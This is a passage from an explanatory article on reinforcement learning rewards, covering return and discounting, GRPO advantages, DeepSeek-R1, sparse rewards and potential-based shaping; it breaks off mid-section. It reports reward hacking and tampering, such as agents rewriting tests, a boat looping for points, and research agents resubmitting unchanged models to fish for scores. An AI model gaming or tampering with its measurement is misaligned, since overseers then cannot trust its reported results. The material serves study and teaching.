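# How reward clarity and feedback loops shape reinforcement learning agents and their risks

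## What are reward, environment and feedback loop, and what makes a reward clear?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike supervised learning, this doesn't require examples labelled with the right answer. Engineers have long used reinforcement learning for board games and robot control, and AI companies now use it to train language models to write software, operate websites and fill in spreadsheets.

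### The training cycle

In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the system that acts the "agent". The environment is everything the agent acts on, including the task, the tools and the means of scoring. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* works through a small example, a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

Each turn of the cycle has four steps. First, the robot observes its situation, which in this simplified version is only whether its battery is high or low. Second, it acts. When the battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its charger. Its policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, might start by giving each of these a one-in-three chance. Third, the environment returns a reward, which is always a single number. The reward is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery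 dies and somebody has to rescue the robot, and 0 most of the time. Fourth, the training procedure updates the policy. A simple way is to keep, for each battery level, a running average of the rewards that followed each action, and to move probability towards the action with the highest average.

The update cannot look at the next reward alone, because an action may pay now and cost later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with later rewards counting for less:

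Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Gₜ is the return from step t onwards, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot's battery is low. The robot searches and finds a can, searches again and runs out of charge, and finds another can after being rescued. Its return over those three steps is 1 − 2.7 + 0.81, or −0.89. If it recharges first and then finds a can on each of the next two steps, its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 1.71. If γ is 0, only the first reward counts, so searching first gives a higher return (1) than recharging first (0).

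Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ is 0.9. Many tasks do end, and one complete attempt, from start to final score, is called an episode.

Small choices in the scoring change what the agent learns. Designers of maze-running robots often give −1 for every step before the exit, so a quick escape scores higher than a slow one. If they instead give +1 at the exit, with no discounting, every escape scores 1 however many steps it takes, so the robot isn't rewarded for speed.

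A language model becomes this kind of agent when a developer connects its output to something that can carry out commands. The model's neural network is the policy. It cannot see the whole state of, say, a large codebase, so it bases each action on its past observations, actions and rewards (*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, 2026). An action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that the model produces one at a time. The environment runs each command once the model has finished it, then returns a new state and a reward (*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The grader is whatever produces the score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and at startups that build training environments, describe a typical task: the model gets a software repository with a bug and edits the code, and the grader runs the tests.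 Training then uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *SAPO* (2026), a paper on training methods for these agents, notes that feedback often comes only at the end of an episode. Language models can also simulate the environment's responses or compute the reward; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers both uses.

### Four meanings of "clear"

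Calling a reward clear may mean that a program can check success. Such a program, for example a test suite or a proof checker, is called a verifier, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training in which a verifier supplies the reward. A program can readily check who won a board game because the rules settle it. Other tasks need some preparation first. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that an answer key makes a competition maths problem trivial to mark, and that test cases with ample coverage do the same for code. Open-ended tasks have many acceptable results and no complete rule for telling good from bad, so developers use human raters or written rubrics and judge models instead.

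Rewards also differ in timing. A dense reward comes at many steps, while a sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end. In a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make a useful chemical, the rate of production can serve as a reward at every moment. In chess, the reward comes only when the game is over, so the learner has to work out which moves caused the result. This problem is called credit assignment. Wei's example of a very slow check is a diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether this is good for a population.

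A reward can be quick and checkable but cover only part of what people want. Most rewards are proxy rewards, measurable quantities that stand in for the designers' real aim. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take them but still lose the game.

The same gap has been measured in software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that it scores each fix with two sets of tests, which the model is not shown. One set fails on the old code and should pass after the repair, while the other passed before and should still pass. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four project maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes without telling them who or what had written each one.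 The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had actually merged. They rejected some fixes for style, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke something else. The sample covers three projects and its newest model dates from 2025, so the study is a poor guide to how well current models write code, but it is better evidence of what tests leave out.

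Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor benchmark, and estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned and so rejected correct solutions, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. These benchmarks are used to measure models, but Barber and Denain describe training tasks of the same design. One researcher they interviewed also complained that many solutions pass the unit tests even though some are better engineered than others.

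The remaining property is whether the agent can alter the measurement itself. Textbook theory assumes that it cannot. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the reward computation outside the agent by definition, because the computation sets the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) notes that this assumption holds in a sealed simulator but fails in the real world, where every task specification exists physically, as a function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head.

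Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, distinguish reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A more accurate reward function helps against gaming, but tampering calls for more secure software and hardware, and protection for any human feedback used to train the reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats influencing this feedback as a separate form of tampering.

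The border between reward gaming and reward tampering is not always sharp. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of toy environments, includes a tomato-watering task with a bucket that the imagined designer overlooked. If the agent stays in the bucket's cell, it changes its own observation and collects the maximum reward, whatever the state of the tomatoes. The paper classifies this as reward gaming, but it counts as tampering under the distinction that Leike and colleagues drew a year later. They called the existing examples of tampering "somewhat contrived" at the time. That description is now out of date. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests, a form of tampering, among the typical patterns in agents that write code or use tools.

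The five tasks below differ on all four properties.

| Task | Can a program check success? | How soon and how often does reward come? | How fully does it cover what people want? | Can the agent alter the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Yes, the rules decide the winner | Once, at the end of the game | Fully, if the aim is to win | No, in a sealed simulator |
| A boat-racing video game scored by points | It can count points; points do not establish that the boat finished | Often, at each target the boat hits | Poorly, if the aim is to win the race | No, in a sealed simulator |
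| Fixing a software bug under tests | Yes, as far as the tests go | Once, when the tests run | Partly; tests miss some faults and most questions of design | Yes, if it can reach the tests or the code that runs them |
| Answering a medical question | Only against an answer key | At once from a key or a rater; much later from the patient's health | Partly; a correct or convincing answer may still be bad advice for this patient | Not a fixed key, but persuasive wording can sway a rater |
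| Running a months-long research project | Only in parts, such as a formal proof or a calculation | Late and rarely, unless someone scores the intermediate steps | Poorly, for any score available early on | Often; the agent may produce the data and reports on which others judge it |

The boat race row shows that a reward can be easy to learn from without measuring the intended goal. The game, CoastRunners, awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that scored well without finishing the race, although OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect progress in it. The points are still a very good signal to learn from, because a program counts them and they come every few seconds. In the medical row, the clarity of the reward depends heavily on the grader. A multiple-choice question with an answer key is much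 like a maths problem, but advice to a worried person is open-ended, and the outcome that matters may never reach whoever is doing the training.

Discussions of which tasks AI can master tend to focus on checking and timing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, says an environment should be resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the agent can start again, make many attempts and get a score for each. CoastRunners meets all three conditions. Wei lists five conditions: agreement on what counts as a good solution, fast checking, checking of many solutions at once, low noise, and a score that ranks solutions by degree. Low noise, which Wei defines as a tight correlation between the check and the quality of the solution, relates to coverage. Neither list includes whether the agent can reach the measuring instrument.

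Agents learn more easily from rewards that are prompt and can be checked. Whether people want what an agent has learned depends on how much of the intended goal the reward covers and how well its measurement is protected from interference. The central question is how far a reward that is easy to learn from also measures what people want, and what happens when it doesn't.

Reward hacking is the usual name for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without doing the task well. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for unintended solutions that earn a high reward in training. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" for much the same behaviour.

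### Three loops on three timescales

A feedback loop is a cycle in which an agent's behaviour produces a signal that changes its later behaviour. In the training loop, that signal is the reward, which is used to update the model's weights.

After release, a feedback loop can also run within one session. For example, a coding agent runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Its weights stay the same, but each step adds to the history it uses to choose its next action, and may also change files or web pages. This loop can affect results considerably. METR gave its agents only one attempt at each bug, with no chance to revise after review as a human developer would, so it did not treat the rejections as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities.

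The slowest loop runs from one generation of models to the next. Barber and Denain report that developers reuse successful attempts from reinforcement learning as examples for a model to imitate in later training, and that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from user data. Leike and colleagues proposed a more deliberate version, recursive reward modelling, in which already trained agents help people judge the next agent's work. In each case, a fault in the measurement can outlast the training run in which it arose. If a weak test suite passes a bad fix, the fix counts as a success, and a later model may learn to imitate it.

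## Why do clear, quick rewards make a task learnable?

Reinforcement learning builds on what an agent has already tried, so the agent has to succeed at least occasionally, and the scores have to distinguish its successes from its failures. Training also takes many scored attempts, so a slow grader slows it down.

### The policy gradient

The can-collecting robot could keep a running average for each of its few actions. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so training changes the weights of its neural network directly. For any answer the model has just written, calculus gives the small change to each weight that would make the same answer more likely next time. The policy gradient method multiplies this change by how much better the answer scored than some reference level, and averages the result over many answers:

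∇J = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)]

Here x is the task, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives that answer. R is the reward, and J is the average reward, which training tries to raise. The symbol ∇ means the direction to move the weights to increase the quantity after it fastest, and E means an average over answers that the model itself produces. The baseline b is a reference level, such as the model's usual score on the task. Training makes answers that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the answer.

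The calculation uses only the reward value from the grader, so a test suite that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail is enough.

How much a model learns from an average attempt depends on its success rate. In the simplest case, where a single weight sets the probability of success, p, through a logistic curve, the amount is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time, about 0.01 (25 times less) for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and zero for one that never succeeds.

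### Comparing answers to the same question

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the final score from the part of the answer written so far. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is hard to learn when the only score comes at the end. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), drops the second network and calculates the baseline from the scores of the model's other answers to the same question.

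The model first answers one question several times. The verifier scores each answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even tokens in a mistaken step that didn't make the final answer wrong. GRPO also uses a clipping rule to limit how much one update can change a probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

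Suppose the model gives eight answers and two of them are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other numbers of correct answers give the following results.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Multiplier on the update |
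|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | none | – | 0 |

The last column follows from a result that Bay and Yearick prove for right-or-wrong rewards. The update points away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, and its length scales with the standard deviation of the group's scores. A group split evenly between right and wrong answers therefore moves the model most.

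Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves this step out, which makes the multiplier the square of the standard deviation. A question with one correct answer out of eight gets about two thirds of the multiplier of an evenly split question under GRPO, but less than half under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore puts relatively more weight on questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this extra weight as a bias, but adds that removing it gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, from which the model might have learned a lot. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised the hardest quarter of the tasks to an average success rate of 99%, while Dr. GRPO reached 88% in the same number of steps. Each simulated task had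 only one adjustable number, so the experiment checks the arithmetic but can't show which method trains a better language model.

### When every answer gets the same score

If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, each score equals the mean and no answer has an advantage over another. The model then learns nothing from the question, despite the computing time used.

If the model's success rate is p and the group has G answers, the chance that the answers are all right or all wrong is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 1% success rate, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85), as do about 53% of groups of 64. At a 0.1% success rate, 98% of groups of 16 contain no success. At a 50% success rate, only about one in 33,000 groups of 16 is all right or all wrong.

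Task difficulty therefore has to match ability, which is a practical problem even with many questions and a good verifier. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems, using records of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had solved each problem in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would. Llama had failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and solved another 7.2% every time.

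Larger groups of answers help, but the size needed rises quickly for hard questions. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 answers give 95% of the signal available from a very large group when the model solves a question half the time. When the model solves it 5% of the time, reaching 95% takes 69 answers.

The right difficulty also changes during training. In the simulation, the share of unanimous groups rose towards 100% as the model mastered its tasks, so training on the same questions became less and less useful. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws new ones until it has enough mixed groups. It learned fastest in the simulation, though it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Resampling doesn't help if the model never succeeds at a task. In that case, developers need easier versions of the task or some reward for partial progress.

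### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a well-known example of a language model learning from clear rewards. DeepSeek trained it on maths, coding and logic problems, starting from a base model that had learned only to continue text and skipping the usual stage of imitating human-written solutions.

The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format. For maths problems, the model had to write its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the known answer. For coding problems, a program ran the model's code against test cases. The format part required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, but nothing in the reward depended on how the model reasoned.

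DeepSeek chose not to use a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an answer is, for these problems because, in its experience, such models are open to reward hacking during large-scale training. It also wanted to avoid retraining them, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Fixed rules have loopholes too, as the benchmarks with weak tests show, but a rule that compares two numbers has fewer than a network's estimate of quality.

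The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. Some accounts, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0% instead of 77.9%. The model's answers also became much longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either.

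Quick checking mattered because the training run produced about 5.3 million answers, 16 for each of 32 questions at each of 10,400 steps. A person marking one a minute would need about 44 working years. Even some automatic checks were too slow. DeepSeek writes that long evaluation times kept it from applying reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, and that R1, the model it developed after R1-Zero, was therefore not much better than its predecessor at those tasks.

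R1-Zero's reward did not cover readability or language consistency, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the text more readable but slightly reduced performance. It also added learned, preference-based reward models for general helpfulness, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

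AI mathematics has since moved far beyond school contests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. The model had also already helped solve long-standing open problems. It's hard to tell how much of this progress comes from verifiable rewards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with driving gains in maths and coding. But OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as the product of pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment research.

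### New ability, or more reliable use of the old?

DeepSeek's paper points out that the base model had been trained on a great deal of maths and code. It could therefore already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether the reward does anything more.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with many attempts, sometimes hundreds. This suggests that RLVR had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve some of the time, while somewhat narrowing the range of problems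 they could solve. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range. DeepSeek had similarly found that small models that imitated R1's reasoning did better than small models that went through the same reinforcement learning themselves.

Greater reliability is still valuable, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

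Training on easy problems may also make harder ones learnable. Suppose a problem takes two independent steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success. If training on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 50%, one attempt in four succeeds, and the model can start learning from the harder problem directly.

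Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, found that longer training can take a model beyond what its base model could do. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of maths, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the base model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Both findings can be true, since the outcome may depend on how long training lasts and which problems it includes.

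A model can sometimes improve even when its rewards have nothing to do with whether its answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

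Shao and colleagues traced the gain from random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. Under the policy gradient formula alone, random rewards should have no effect on average, because they push any given answer down as often as up. But clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently, so random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which it cannot run, and its answers are more often correct when it does. After training, it wrote code more than 90% of the time, up from 65%.

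Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation. When they gave the Qwen model the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, which suggests it had seen the test problems before. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data, and only correct rewards brought steady improvement on these.

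Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later also used random rewards as a control in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, where they trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on 10,000 open-ended instructions. Random rewards raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's score on a maths benchmark from 54.0 to 59.7, about the same as a learned reward model did (59.6), but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by about one point. But on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, random rewards raised the smaller model's average only from 9.6 to 11.0, while the learned reward model raised it to 28.8.

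At least for Qwen models, a higher maths score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the reward, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same gain. The content of the reward has mattered a great deal in experiments with fresh problems or tasks the base model did poorly. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they don't show how much the largest training runs now add.

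### Agents that work towards a score

A quick, automatic score also helps an agent whose weights stay the same. The AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme produced two relevant studies in August 2026. One had agents do research on problems with good measurements, and the other asked models to judge research proposals. Both studies looked at agents and models in use rather than in training, so they are not direct evidence about what reinforcement learning can teach.

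In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, reward hacking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent tried again. A method got credit only if it improved every benchmark, and it failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

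For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When agents worked towards a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, so the breadth of the measurement mattered as well as its speed. The study also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

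Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The study is therefore better evidence that repeated scoring helps than that the agents' first ideas were good.

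The task in the second study, judging research proposals, has no such score. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals, discuss their disagreements and rate the proposals again. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which the ratings differed clearly and the raters were confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance, although they were among the strongest on general tests of agents.

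The human ratings show why proposals like these would be hard to use as a training task. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only an estimated 53% of the time, so a single expert's opinion would have been a very noisy reward.

Other tests from late 2026 gave broadly similar results. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' proposals with work that researchers later published. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches.

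Models do much better at choosing experiments when they can see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test decided what to try, and a separate coding agent ran each experiment and reported back. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, though the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model could use the results of each experiment to choose the next, whereas in TASTE it had to choose from the proposals alone.

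Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to test. The researchers warn that some of the more serious faults may appear only when a model has been working for days, and that safety research on these could progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

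## What can be done when success is clear but comes late or rarely?

A program can check whether an agent has escaped from a maze or found the answer to an obscure question, but an untrained agent may hardly ever succeed. Training then has almost no successes to reinforce. Developers can add rewards for partial progress or for reaching new places. These rewards often speed up learning, but they can also change what the agent learns to do.

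### Twenty right choices in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step one of two actions is right. The agent scores 1 if it gets all 20 right and 0 otherwise. An agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) attempts. Under GRPO, the agent learns only from groups of attempts with mixed scores. If each group has 16 attempts, only about one group in 65,536 would contain a success. With ten more steps, the chance that a single attempt succeeds would fall below one in a billion.

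If the grader reports after every action whether it was right, a wrong action reveals the right one, so an agent that remembers the reports knows the whole sequence after one attempt. If a mistake ends the attempt, the agent fails at most 20 times before it succeeds. Even a single check at the halfway point greatly reduces the number of attempts. The agent needs about 1,024 to find the first ten actions and, once it can repeat them reliably, about 1,024 more to find the rest. Gradual methods such as the policy gradient need more attempts but benefit in the same way.

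The check has to be correct, though. If it marks the wrong action at step 7 as correct, an agent that follows it fails every time and would do better by guessing.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard example of this problem. DeepMind's DQN agent, published in 2015, learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It played many of them as well as a human tester, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a room, jump over a rolling skull and pick up a key. Most mistakes are fatal, so random play almost never reaches the key.

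Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber published in 2019, got much further by keeping an archive of the places it had reached, each with a saved copy of the game. It repeatedly restored one of these copies, played randomly from there and added any new places to the archive. In the 20-step task, an agent that could always resume from its furthest point after a mistake would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all. Go-Explore then trained a neural network to reproduce the best routes without saved copies. It averaged more than 43,000 points, and more than 650,000 when the researchers supplied some knowledge of the game.

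Agents that work on live websites can rarely restore an earlier state, but developers can help them past the hard part in other ways. *Reinforcing Agentic Search Via Reward Density Optimization* (2026), for example, combines rewards for sub-goals with hints for attempts that have stalled.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding rewards for partial progress is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward while it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty while it headed away.

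Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells the case with small numbers. Four positions in a row lead to a goal. Each move between positions, forwards or backwards, costs 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Riding straight from the first position to the goal therefore earns 100 − 3 = 97 points. Suppose the designer now adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. Moving back once and forward again then earns −1 − 1 + 3 = +1, so with no discounting, the agent does best by repeating this detour forever and never reaching the goal.

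Klassen's alternative assigns the positions values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, assigns the goal 9 as well, and adds the change in value to the reward for each move. Moving forward still adds 3 to the reward, but moving back now subtracts 3.

| Route | Original reward | With +3 for each forward move | With the change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back and forward on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
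| Ten steps back and forward | 77 | 116 | 86 |

With the change in value, every route gets the same 9 extra points, so the straight route stays 2 points ahead of the route with one detour.

### Why a difference in potential is safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s that can express how promising the state looks, such as minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

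F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every other middle term, so only the first and last terms remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts the expected return of every policy from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. In a task without an end, discounting shrinks the last term towards zero if the potentials are bounded.

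When γ is 1, the bonuses around any loop sum to zero. An agent that passes through states with potentials 0, 3, 6 and 3, then returns to the first, receives bonuses of +3, +3, −3 and −3. Its net reward is just the usual penalty for four moves.

The condition on the final state matters most when episodes can end in different ways. If a crash ended the ride at a potential of 9 and a safe stop ended it at 0, the bonuses would reward crashing more than stopping safely. Klassen's goal can safely have a potential of 9 because it is the only end state. Subtracting 9 from every potential in the example would make the goal's potential zero and leave every bonus unchanged.

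Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use other bonuses safely.

The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common methods, the bonus leads to the same updates as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. The potential is in effect a first guess at the value of each state. If it equalled the true value under the best policy, the agent would only have to look one step ahead. In a grid where moves worked about 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues based their guess on the number of moves left, which they estimated by dividing the distance to the goal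 by 0.8. A poor guess can lead the agent into dead ends that it takes a long time to learn to avoid. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping, although the results depended less on the size of the bonuses.

Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct a bad reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, whatever policy earned the most points would still be the best policy after adding a potential-based bonus, even if it never finished the race. The theorem also covers only the best policy for a given reward. Training usually stops before finding that policy, so shaping can still affect which imperfect policy comes out.

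### Curiosity and the noisy television

A curiosity bonus, unlike a useful potential, can work without any idea of where progress lies. In a common version, a second neural network learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent's bonus is the size of the prediction error. Familiar places become predictable, so they come to give a smaller bonus than new ones.

Random events never become predictable, however, so an agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can keep earning it from them. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error stays at 0.25 no matter how long the agent watches. A new corridor may earn a larger bonus on the first few visits, but that bonus falls towards zero, so the agent can end up watching the screen instead. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a simulated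 maze and letting the agent change the channel. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

Another method from 2018, random network distillation, partly avoids the problem. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The bonus is again the error, in this case the second network's, but the list depends only on what the agent sees now, so randomness in what happens next doesn't add to the error. An agent trained this way beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations, and sometimes finished the first level. However, a television that kept showing new pictures could still generate bonuses for a long time.

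Curiosity bonuses of this kind aren't differences in potential, so Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that adding them leaves the optimal policy unchanged. As long as the bonus is large, an agent may get more reward from exploring than from doing the task.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

For language models, it is natural to give partial rewards for the reasoning that leads to an answer. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on maths solutions that people had marked step by step. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems, and compared the results with those from rewarding final answers alone.

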